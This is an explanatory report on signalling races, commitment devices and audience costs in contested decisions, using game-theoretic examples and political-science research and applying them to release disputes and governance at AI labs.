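# Public signalling races and commitment devices in contested institutional decisions

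## What a public declaration can do in a dispute

When members of an organisation disagree about an important decision, some of them usually say publicly where they stand before the meeting meant to settle it. A chief executive tells a conference that a product will ship this spring. A director publishes an article opposing the launch, and staff sign an open letter. A public declaration is a statement of position or intent that the speaker knows others can see and later hold against them. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked on such statements since the 1950s and found that a declaration can settle a dispute without changing anybody's mind about the merits.

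A public declaration matters most where several parties share authority. A sole owner can listen to everyone and then decide. In a larger organisation, the board hires and fires the chief executive, but the chief executive runs the organisation and usually knows more about it than the board. Staff can quit, investors can withhold money, and a regulator may be able to forbid the decision. No party can be sure of getting its way alone, so each has to guess what the others will do.

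### Who can overrule whom in an AI lab

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have unusually complicated lines of authority. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a commercial company under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the arrangement took effect in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

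Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a stand-in decides whether to release a model after an internal group has assessed the risks. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can overrule him and halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission. The attorney general must also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely oversee themselves.

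At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake picks four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that public shareholders therefore cannot normally swing any vote, unless most of the founders cannot agree, in which case their share follows the split among the public's votes. Stokel-Walker could not find a clear answer in the company's prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

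Formal powers only partly determine how a dispute ends. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days under pressure from staff and investors.

People in and around these bodies speak publicly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He now sits on the safety committee, and anyone can compare its decisions with what he wrote. The following month, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, made their case to the same committee in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

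### A game of Chicken

In an invented dispute, a lab's chief executive wants to release a new model this month, and the chair of the board wants to wait for outside tests. Each can hold out or give way. If both hold out, the quarrel turns into an open crisis and the lab loses customers and staff. If both give way, they settle on a small trial release. If only one gives way, the other wins outright. The payoffs below are numbers showing how much each player values each result, with the chief executive's first.

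| | Chair holds out | Chair gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Chief executive holds out** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Chief executive gives way** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives the best outcome for that player, given what the other does. If the chair holds out, the chief executive does better by giving way (1 against 0). If he gives way, she does better by holding out (4 against 3). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player would want to switch alone. The two obvious equilibria in this game are that she holds out and he gives way, or the reverse. The compromise in the bottom right corner is not an equilibrium, because each player would be tempted to go back on it.

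Games with this pattern are called Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) contains a version in which two countries must each decide whether to mobilise troops over a disputed territory.

There is a third equilibrium, in which each player holds out at random with probability one half. Holding out then yields 2 on average (half of 4), and so does giving way (half of 1 plus half of 3), so neither player has a reason to change. But one time in four both hold out and the lab gets its crisis. The Nobel Prize paper points to making losing less painful as a remedy. If the loser gets 2 instead of 1, the equilibrium chance of each player holding out falls to one third, and the chance of a crisis falls to one in nine.

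All this assumes that each player knows the table, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge. Everyone can know the same thing without it being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. Once a student says it aloud, they all know that the others know it too.

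### Winning by giving up an option

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that more freedom of choice can be a handicap in a dispute, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling later admitted in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had come to the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding text of game theory, not the text itself.

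The table above shows why. Removing the bottom row means the chief executive can no longer give way. If the chair knows this, he chooses between payoffs of 0 and 1, and takes 1. She then gets 4, which is more than she would get from the compromise and more than her average of 2 in the unpredictable equilibrium. She gains from having fewer choices because his only reason for holding out was the hope that she would back down.

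People can rarely remove an option, but they can make it worse for themselves. Suppose giving way would now bring the chief executive embarrassment or lost authority, lowering her payoff by 2. If the chair holds out, giving way leaves her with 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 she gets from a crisis. She will then hold out whatever he does. The penalty has to exceed 1 in this game. If it were only 0.5, giving way would still leave her with 0.5, and the chair could still wait for her to do so. This fits the general rule in the Nobel Prize paper that commitments win few concessions when reversing them carries only a small penalty.

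In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit is useless if the seller knows better. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away, and the seller can see that the limit is now real. However, the seller can offer the third party a little money to cancel the bet.

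A commitment device is anything that makes it damaging or impossible to change course later. A bet is one example, and Schelling thought "a loud declaration by itself" could also work under some conditions. The speaker must stand to lose an intolerable amount of prestige or bargaining reputation by retreating, and people must be certain to find out about the retreat. The opponent must also understand all of this, or the speaker gives up flexibility for nothing. Political scientists call the loss a speaker suffers in front of those who heard the promise an audience cost.

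Negotiators can also commit themselves by relying on limits that other people impose. Schelling's buyer could be an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Schelling also noted that union officials sometimes stir up their members before wage talks until the officials could not accept less than they are demanding, even if they wanted to. A chief executive who tells the board that her engineers would walk out over a delay is in much the same position, particularly if she encouraged them to feel that way.

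Schelling offered logic and examples here, but no measurements. He conceded that an observer can seldom tell a calculated commitment from an accidental one, and that even the people involved may not know how strong a commitment is. If both sides use the tactic, they can end up in the top left corner of the table.

### Binding, informing and coordinating

A public declaration attaches a penalty to backing down, and it may also give listeners information and help them act together. Comparing declarations with cheap talk, meaning statements that people can make and break without penalty, helps show how much these other effects depend on the penalty.

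**Binding the speaker.** Cheap talk does not change the payoffs, so it cannot bind anyone as Schelling's bet does. It might still work if the listener believes it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) proposed two tests for whether the listener should believe a message. A message is self-committing if, once believed, it gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false.

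The chief executive's bare remark that she will hold out passes only one of these tests. It is self-committing, because if the chair believes her, he gives way, and she then wants to hold out. But it is not self-signalling, because she would want him to believe it even if she secretly planned to give way, since his belief would get her 3 instead of 1. The chair therefore has good reason to ignore it. He can also make the same remark himself, and then the two cancel out. Even so, Farrell (1987) showed in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that talk can bring about partial coordination between rivals in a contest like this, but never complete coordination if their interests conflict even slightly.

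Cheap talk can inform listeners very well if they and the speaker want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin imagined a firm that has a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. In their first version, she is happiest in the job that suits her. She tells the truth, and the firm believes her because a lie would land her in the wrong job. In their second version, she wants the demanding job whatever her ability. She would claim to be able even if she weren't, so the firm learns nothing from the claim and ignores it. This also hurts an able applicant who tells the truth, because the firm's safest choice is to give everyone the easy job.

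Most real cases fall in between. Suppose Sally would like to exaggerate a little, but not so much that she gets work she cannot handle. Precise claims then fail, because the firm would discount them and she would inflate them further. Rough categories can still work, because if the firm distinguishes only "average" from "excellent", the only lie available may exaggerate more than she wants. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved this in 1982, and found that claims have to get vaguer as the two sides' interests diverge.

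A safety researcher who shares the board's aims can just report what she found. If the board suspects that she wants a delay regardless of the results, it will discount her warnings, including the accurate ones. A declaration that puts something at stake can then be more convincing. A director who pledges to resign if the model ships gives up little if he would have resigned anyway, but a lot if he would rather have stayed. The pledge is therefore better evidence of his view than the same opinion stated without a pledge. It is evidence of how strongly he feels, but he may still be wrong about the model.

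A public declaration can help people act together because they all hear it together, even if it tells them no new facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a puzzle. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so everybody present already knows that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this anyway and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy people have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if the other were the only messy one, that person would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring. Each concludes that their own face must be messy too, and both wipe at the second ring. Without the announcement, they might never have worked this out.

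Employees who privately doubt a release can fail to act because each is unsure whether the others doubt it or would say so. A single open statement may be enough to get them to act, and the speaker need not risk or give up anything to make it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, and they work when people want to do the same thing and only need to agree on what it is, as when two friends choose a restaurant.

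The effect of a declaration is less clear when joining in is risky. Farrell and Rabin discussed two hunters who each get 9 if both hunt a stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. Each hunter therefore wants the other to hunt the stag, even if she plans to hunt rabbits herself, so the game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that a promise to hunt the stag is worthless here. Farrell and Rabin took his argument seriously but suspected that talking would still help a good deal. An employee who hears colleagues say they will protest must likewise judge whether to rely on what they say.

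### The race to speak first

In the earlier example of the chief executive and the chair, suppose the outside testers will report on Friday and the board meets on Monday. Either player can make a public declaration, and would lose 2 by abandoning it. Whoever declares first can expect a payoff of 4, and the other is left with 1.

In a signalling race, each actor gains by declaring a position before the others, so actors declare before they have the evidence to support their positions. If the chief executive plans to speak on Thursday, the chair has reason to speak on Wednesday. The chief executive can anticipate this, so she has reason to speak on Tuesday. Schelling described the pure case, a culture in which a spoken oath is absolutely binding and each bargainer knows the other's limit. In that case, he wrote, "the object is to be first with a firm offer".

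Suppose the chief executive moves first and announces on Tuesday that the model will ship this month. On Friday the testers report a serious flaw. Winning is now worth 2 to her instead of 4, and the other payoffs are unchanged. If she had kept quiet, she would now do better by giving way, getting 1 rather than 0 if the chair held out and 3 rather than 2 if he gave way. He would know this and hold out, and the release would wait. But her announcement lowers her payoff from giving way by 2, so she does better by pressing on, getting 0 rather than −1 if he holds out and 2 rather than 1 if he gives way. She presses on, he gives way, and the flawed model ships.

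The dispute reached lock-in on Tuesday, although the board does not meet until Monday. In this report, lock-in is the point after which new evidence or argument can no longer change the outcome. How firm it is depends on the penalty for retreating and on how significant the new findings are. With a penalty of 2, she would reconsider only if findings pushed the value of winning below 1. With a penalty of 3, that value would have to fall below zero, meaning she would have to think getting her own way was worse than the open crisis.

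## How audience costs bind a speaker

The chief executive in the invented dispute shipped a flawed model because retreating would have lowered her payoff by 2, a penalty the example simply assumed. Researchers who study where such penalties come from have mostly looked at governments threatening one another with war. After 1945 the United States had security commitments around the world and needed a way to make its threats of war believable, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. Schelling's idea of binding oneself offered a way to do this.

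Suppose a speaker has declared a position and then meets resistance. Let C be what conceding is worth to her before any penalty, H what holding out is worth, and a the audience cost. She holds firm if

C − a < H

To keep a speaker from conceding, the audience cost has to be larger than C − H, which is what she would otherwise gain by conceding. In the chief executive's original game, C is 1 and H is 0 if the chair holds out, so the penalty had to exceed 1. The declaration doesn't change what a speaker does if she already prefers holding out, or if she would gain more by conceding than the audience cost takes away. It changes her behaviour only when she would gain by conceding, but by less than the audience cost.

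### A crisis that gets harder to leave

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon modelled an international crisis as a "war of attrition", a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on, so a leader can back down with little penalty at the start but not later.

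Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, worked through a simple case in which each leader would lose 6 from a war. The first leader's audience cost rises by 2 a day and the second's by 1. After three days, backing down would hurt the first leader as much as a war, so from then on she will not do it. The second leader reaches that point only after six days. If both know all this, he can see that on day three he will have to either concede and lose 3 or fight and lose 6. He would concede, and since he loses nothing by conceding on the first day, he does it then, and the first leader, whose audience is harsher, gets the prize without a fight.

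Leaders don't know how much their opponents fear a war. In Fearon's model, they learn about it during the crisis, because a leader who stays in as the audience costs of backing down rise probably fears war less than one who quits. But the rising audience costs can also trap a leader who did not want to fight at the start. If backing down becomes worse than war for both leaders before either learns enough about the other, they go to war. The next section discusses this danger.

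Fearon concluded that a leader gains from being more exposed to audience costs. Özyurt kept the structure of Fearon's game but assumed that each leader might be stubborn, meaning unwilling to back down under any circumstances, and that ordinary leaders could pretend to be stubborn. Under these assumptions, the leader with the milder audience can have the advantage. Waiting does more harm to the leader with the harsher audience, so she keeps waiting only if her opponent seems likely to give up soon. In equilibrium, he therefore gives up at a higher rate than she does, so if he still hasn't backed down after a few days, he looks stubborn sooner than she does.

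A harsh audience becomes a handicap when the odds that a leader is stubborn exceed the value of the prize divided by the cost of war. If the prize is worth 1 and a war costs 4, the probability that the leader is stubborn must be above 20%. If the prize is also worth 4, it must be above 50%. A harsh audience is therefore more likely to be a handicap in a dispute over something minor, or among people already known for never giving in.

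### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways a leader can convince an opponent that she means what she says. A leader who ties her hands will suffer if she backs down later, but loses nothing if she keeps her word. A leader who sinks costs spends resources now that she can't recover, whatever happens later. A director who publicly promises to resign if a model ships is tying his hands. If he spends his own money on an outside test of the model, he is sinking costs.

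Fearon found that nobody bluffs in equilibrium with either method, and that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though doing so carries a higher risk of war. An example using numbers from *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) makes the second result less puzzling.

A defender holds a prize that a challenger wants. A resolved defender values it at 3 and an unresolved one at 0.8. The defender would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 1.5. A resolved defender therefore expects 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 from a war, more than the 0 it gets by giving up the prize. An unresolved defender expects 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02, so it would rather give up the prize. The challenger doesn't know which kind of defender it is facing. Even if it were sure the defender would fight, it would attack one time in three, because some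 challengers want the prize enough to fight for it.

A defender can signal resolve by sinking costs, which means spending money up front. An unresolved defender that passed for a resolved one would keep the prize two times in three, which is worth 0.53 to it. A resolved defender therefore has to spend at least 0.53, so that an unresolved one gains nothing by pretending. This works, but the defender loses the money even if no challenger ever attacks.

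With tied hands, the unresolved defender holds firm if backing down (0 − a) is worse for it than fighting (−1.02), so an audience cost above 1.02 commits it to fight. It accepts this commitment because it keeps the prize two times in three and fights at a loss one time in three, for an average payoff of 0.19, which is better than giving up. Both kinds of defender make the threat and would carry it out, so neither incurs the audience cost. But the unresolved defender now fights wars that it would otherwise have avoided by conceding.

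Tying one's hands doesn't always add to the danger. If challengers who were certain to face a fight stayed away only 40% of the time, an unresolved defender would find it too risky to commit itself to fighting. A resolved defender could then stake an audience cost of just over 0.53, and the unresolved one would keep quiet because the expected cost of backing down would cancel out the gain from bluffing.

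Sawada and colleagues were more interested in speakers who cannot create a large audience cost. Suppose challengers would again stay away two times in three, but the defender can stake at most 0.6. That stake is too small to make an unresolved defender fight or to deter it from making the threat, so bluffing returns. If resolved and unresolved defenders are equally common, the equations imply that an unresolved defender makes the threat in two cases out of nine. Challengers know this, so they attack 57% of the time after a threat, instead of 33%, and face resolved defenders more often.

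They also proposed an alternative in which the defender fixes a rule for what it will spend in each case before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. Because it cannot depart from the rule, an unresolved defender cannot imitate a resolved one, and a token payment is enough to tell them apart. The averages below come from the same equations, with equal numbers of resolved and unresolved defenders and a token payment of 0.1.

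| Method | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Audience cost above 1.02 | 1.15 | 33% |
| Audience cost of at most 0.6 | 0.73 | 29% |
| Money spent up front | 0.78 | 17% |
| Money spent under a rule fixed in advance | 1.00 | 17% |

The first and third rows reproduce Fearon's second result, with a better payoff for the defender and twice the risk of war. The second row shows that a modest public promise can be worse than a sunk-cost signal, giving the defender a lower payoff and a higher risk of war.

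A rule fixed in advance can reverse the usual meaning of spending. If 90% of defenders are resolved, having the unresolved 10% pay costs less, so a defender shows resolve by doing nothing. Sawada and colleagues suggested using laws or automated systems to hold a government to such a rule, and pointed to the American DEFCON system, which links threat levels to pre-planned military preparations. The scheme works only if the defender cannot rewrite the rule once it knows its own position. An organisation that can amend its policies by a board vote would struggle to meet that condition.

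Few real actions fit neatly into one category. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising an army costs money straight away and also improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive later. When he modelled both effects together, bluffing became possible in equilibrium again.

Quek (2020) noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the speaker incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the speaker does next. Two other combinations of timing and dependence are therefore possible.

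| | Speaker pays whatever happens | Payment depends on keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Speaker pays later** | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs |

If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A reducible cost is one the speaker pays now but can recover by following through. For example, if a government builds bomb shelters before threatening war, the shelters offset some of their cost if war comes, because fewer civilians die. For an AI lab, the equivalents might be an outside audit (sunk), the wages of a permanent testing team (installment), a deposit that a third party returns if the lab keeps its promise (reducible) and a public pledge (tied hands).

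Quek tested all four kinds of costly signal experimentally. Each made a threat more credible when the costs were high. When the costs were low, only reducible costs helped, and the other three did no better than a costless statement. Public pledges are often the least costly of the four to make, so this result casts doubt on how much credibility they add.

### Why an audience would punish a reversal

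The audience's anger is an assumption in the models, and political scientists have offered several explanations for it. People may dislike inconsistency in itself, or see a retreat as a sign that the leader is incompetent. They may also worry that nobody will believe the leader, or the country, next time. Or they may have disliked the policy from the start, in which case they are punishing the leader for making the threat rather than for backing down.

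Kenneth Schultz, another political scientist, objected in 1999 that bluffing is sometimes a good strategy, so it is unclear why sensible voters would punish a leader for getting caught at it. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, answered by working out which rule for keeping or dismissing a leader would serve citizens best. In their model, the leader may want war more than the citizens do, because leaders suffer less from it.

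Citizens do best if a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down fares worse than one who never started it. Whether she should also fare worse than a leader who goes to war depends on the costs of war and on how much the country already has. In some circumstances, citizens do better by punishing the leader who fights.

A board could apply the same distinction by penalising a chief executive for announcing a release date before the test results were in, but not for changing the date afterwards. This would discourage premature announcements. If she were also penalised for changing the date, she would have a reason to ship a flawed model.

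### What the experiments found

In 2007, Michael Tomz published the survey experiment that most later researchers have copied. Respondents read about a hypothetical international crisis in which a leader either threatened force and then backed down, or stayed out altogether. Tomz also randomly varied the other country's military strength, its motives and the interests at stake, so that respondents would not assume different details depending on what the leader did. They disapproved more of the leader who made an empty threat than of the one who stayed out.

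Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz's results do not fully fit Fearon's theory. Tomz found that the penalty for backing down was larger once fighting had started, but found no sign that a president could increase it beforehand through displays of force. If so, a leader could not raise the penalty step by step during a crisis, as Fearon's 1994 model requires. In Trager and Vavreck's own experiment, the penalty did depend on the president's language, so a speaker may have some control over how tightly a declaration binds.

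Tomz's comparison also mixes two reactions. People may disapprove of a leader who makes an empty threat because she broke her word, or because she made a threat at all. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated the two in 2016, calling the first an inconsistency cost and the second a belligerence cost. Separating them requires a third leader, who makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose that 60% of people approve of staying out, 50% of threatening and fighting, and 35% of threatening and backing down. Tomz's comparison would give an audience cost of 25 points, but 10 of those points reflect dislike of getting involved at all, and only the other 15 give the leader a reason to keep her word.

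As Ashworth and Ramsay noted, Kertzer and Brutger also stressed that citizens differ in how they react. This matters in a divided organisation. If half the staff opposed a release, they might be relieved when the chief executive abandons it, while the half who supported her might feel let down. The penalty she faces then depends on which half can punish her.

All these experiments surveyed people on the speaker's own side. But an audience cost only helps a speaker win a dispute if the opponent knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested that part of the theory in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 Americans a scenario in which an unnamed Country A objects to a US military base in a neighbouring country. In one version, Country A makes no threat. In the other, its leader threatens to remove the base by force, the United States says the base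 is staying, and Country A does nothing. The participants then guessed whether the people of Country A would approve of how their leader handled the dispute.

The empty threat lowered the approval participants expected by 28.6 percentage points. The effect was similar whether Country A was a democracy (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0). Before participants learned how the crisis ended, the threat had also raised the share who thought an attack was likely, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship.

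This is good evidence that people who receive a threat can work out that the speaker will be penalised for abandoning it. But the participants were members of the public who read a short story and had no decision to make. The design also cannot separate the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for belligerence. Takei and colleagues accepted this because they only wanted to know whether outsiders expected some penalty.

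### What historians found

The case against audience costs comes mainly from actual crises. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Leaders nearly always avoided clear commitments. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment the speaker didn't already have. When leaders did issue a plain ultimatum, it was almost always because they had already resolved to fight.

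Snyder and Borghard also found that publics cared about the policy more than about consistency. They found no case in which a public that preferred peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where voters did punish weakness, they had usually wanted a hard line already and would have been angry even if the leader had never threatened anything. Authoritarian opponents didn't seem to reason about democratic leaders' audiences the way the theory requires.

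The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar view in 2012. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he studied great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, looking for signs that the other side understood the democratic leader's predicament. He found little sign that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave serious weight to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. This should have been an easy case, since Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on television and Fearon had used the speech as an example.

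Defenders of the theory replied that crises are a biased sample. If leaders expect severe punishment for an empty threat, they won't make one, so historians will find few punishments, however severe they would have been. Opponents of a leader with a demanding audience may also give in before there is a crisis to study. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, also objected that in several of Trachtenberg's cases both sides had ruled out force, so nobody should have expected a threat of force to bind anyone. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, shared the critics' doubts about the theory but found their evidence unconvincing.

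Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to avoid the selection problem by estimating each country's audience costs from a model of how disputes start and develop. They found that a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because it can expect its opponent to back down. They also found that these costs discourage other countries from starting disputes with it, and estimated that higher audience costs would, on balance, make the world more peaceful.

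The selection argument is a fair answer to the missing punishments but a weaker one to the vagueness of leaders' threats. A leader who believed that a binding threat would win the dispute should sometimes make one, but Snyder and Diesing found that leaders kept their options open. Their caution suggests that they expected to suffer for a broken promise and didn't think the bargaining advantage was worth the risk. The experiment by Takei and colleagues shows that ordinary Americans can perceive another leader's audience costs, but the historical objection concerned rulers like Khrushchev. Sawada and colleagues judged that there is evidence for audience costs, but less for costs large enough to commit anyone. If they are right, the table row with the small audience cost is the realistic one.

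### Where a declaration stops binding

A vague declaration gives the speaker a way out. Snyder and Borghard listed some of the excuses governments have used, such as claiming that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, that a concession on another matter has settled the issue, or that a minor measure such as boycotting the opponent's Olympics counted as carrying out the threat. The opponent may also help the speaker save face. A lab that promises to release a model "when it is ready" commits itself to almost nothing. If it promises not to release the model before a named outside group has published its results, anyone can tell whether it kept its word.

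Even a precise promise binds only if people can see the breach. Ashworth and Ramsay treated separately the case where citizens know that their leader reached a settlement but don't know its terms, and gave the secret concessions that ended the Cuban missile crisis as an example. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that a free press was one of the factors that affect the size of a country's audience costs. Outsiders can usually see that a lab has released a model, but they may not be able to tell whether the lab first ran every test it had promised.

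The third weakness is that the gain from breaking the promise may be larger than the penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme case, in which the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of rival states. The United States might want to promise not to use it that way, since frightened rivals could otherwise attack first. A public promise would reassure them only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded what an aggressive American government stood to gain, and that gain could be enormous.

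The audience might also be unwilling or unable to punish. American voters may not object to a broken promise to a foreign adversary if they benefit from it. Other governments normally hold a state to its word because they will have to deal with it again, but a state that dominated everyone else could ignore them. The people who made the promise may also leave office or change their minds, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of what their successors will want. Patell and Guest concluded that audience costs would probably not be enough on their own. They were more optimistic about putting assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. This is one of Quek's reducible costs, but a large enough prize would outweigh the lost assets too.

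An AI lab can face a smaller version of this. A promise to delay risky releases is easy to keep while the lab has nothing risky to release. Once it has a model worth billions, the embarrassment of breaking the promise may no longer be enough to make the lab keep its word. The labs' revisions of their safety policies, discussed later, raise the same issue.

### From states to organisations

The hold-firm condition is arithmetic and applies to a chief executive as well as to a president. In both cases, people must also be able to recognise a breach, somebody must be able to punish it, and the opponent must know this. Organisations may meet some of these requirements more easily than states do. A board can dismiss a chief executive at any meeting, and staff and customers can leave, while voters usually have to wait for an election.

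The audience does not have to be large. Takei and colleagues cited work by Jessica Weeks suggesting that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as high as democracies do. A dictator has no voters to fear, but a small circle of insiders may be able to remove him. A board is more like that circle than like an electorate.

The sizes of the penalties found in the experiments do not carry over to institutions. The experiments measured what citizens think of leaders who threaten military force, usually in a made-up country. Employees judging a chief executive have salaries and perhaps shares at stake, know more about the decision than voters know about a foreign crisis, and may be afraid to show disapproval. They might also be angry only about the policy, in which case the chief executive would face the same penalty even without a public declaration.

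How strongly audience costs bind a speaker also depends greatly on whether the audience forgives a reversal that follows new evidence. None of these experiments tested this with a board or a workforce. In the invented dispute, the chief executive pressed on after the testers reported a flaw. If her board and staff accepted the flaw as a good excuse, her penalty for giving way might fall from 2 to 0.5. If the chair held out, she would then get 0.5 from giving way and 0 from pressing on; if he gave way, she would get 2.5 from giving way and 2 from pressing on. She would give way in either case, and the release would be delayed.

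## When both sides commit first

In the invented dispute over a release date, the chief executive gained from her announcement because the chair of the board hadn't made one. If he had declared just as publicly that he would never approve a release before the outside tests, both would have faced a penalty for giving way. A commitment device can help one side if only that side uses it, but leave both worse off if both do. How much they lose depends largely on the size of the penalty. This is easiest to see when the two sides are dividing a fixed amount.

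### Two claims on 100 units

Suppose the research and product departments of a lab have to divide 100 units of computing time. If neither department head makes a public claim beforehand, they split it evenly. But either head can publicly announce that her department must have 60. If she then accepts less, she suffers a penalty, p, such as embarrassment in front of her staff. If only one head makes the claim, she gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both do, each gets 50 and suffers the penalty. The research head's result comes first in each cell.

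| | Product claims 60 | Product keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Research claims 60** | 50 − p, 50 − p | 60, 40 |
| **Research keeps quiet** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

With a penalty of 5, if the product head claims 60, the research head gets 45 by claiming too and 40 by keeping quiet. If the product head keeps quiet, the research head gets 60 by claiming and 50 by keeping quiet. Claiming is better for her either way. The product head is in the same position, so both claim and each gets 45, although each would have had 50 if neither had claimed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a choice that is best whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made it.

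With a penalty of 15, a department head who answers a claim with another claim gets 35, while one who keeps quiet gets 40. Each wants to claim only if the other does not, so the game is Chicken. The first to claim gets 60, and the other does best to accept 40. With a penalty of 5, neither gains by claiming first, because the other would claim anyway.

The damage is greatest at a penalty of 10, where the game changes from one kind to the other, because smaller penalties do less harm when incurred and larger ones discourage claiming. Just below 10, both sides claim and each gets little more than 40. Above 10, if they have to choose at the same moment, there is an equilibrium in which each claims at random. With a penalty of 15, each claims two times in three and gets 43.3 on average, while with a penalty of 40, each claims only one time in four and averages 47.5.

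A heavy penalty can also be a disadvantage here. If the penalty is 15 for the research head and only 5 for the product head, the product head will make a claim whatever the research head does, and the research head does best to keep quiet and take 40. A heavy penalty helped Schelling's bargainers because it stopped them from giving way. In this example, two rival claims always end in a settlement, so a heavier penalty only makes that settlement worse for the person who bears it.

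In 2005, the political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar found a similar problem in a fuller bargaining model. When two negotiators face similar penalties for falling short of a public demand, each has reason to demand a lot, but they cannot both get what they demand. Both would do better if they could agree to make no public demands, which may be one reason governments negotiate in secret.

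### When the talks can fail

The department heads always settle because accepting 50 and paying the penalty of 15 leaves them with 35, whereas they get nothing without a deal. If the penalty were above 50, two rival claims would leave them without a deal.

The economist Vincent Crawford was the first to turn Schelling's idea into a formal model of such breakdowns. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), two bargainers state their demands before they know how painful it would be to back down. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns this and then decides whether to back down. The talks fail if both stand firm.

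*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) finds that even when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk of disagreement. Each side makes a bold demand because the other will probably be able to retreat, and occasionally neither can.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that the demands can become extreme. Pei (2025) explains why in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. Suppose the department heads can now commit to any share, at a small cost, and incompatible commitments leave both with nothing. Neither would commit to 50 or less, because staying flexible does at least as well and is free. So anyone who commits demands more than half, and two such demands are always incompatible. Moderation then has no benefit, because a demand for 60 is just as incompatible with a rival's commitment as a demand for 100, and 100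 brings more if the rival is flexible.

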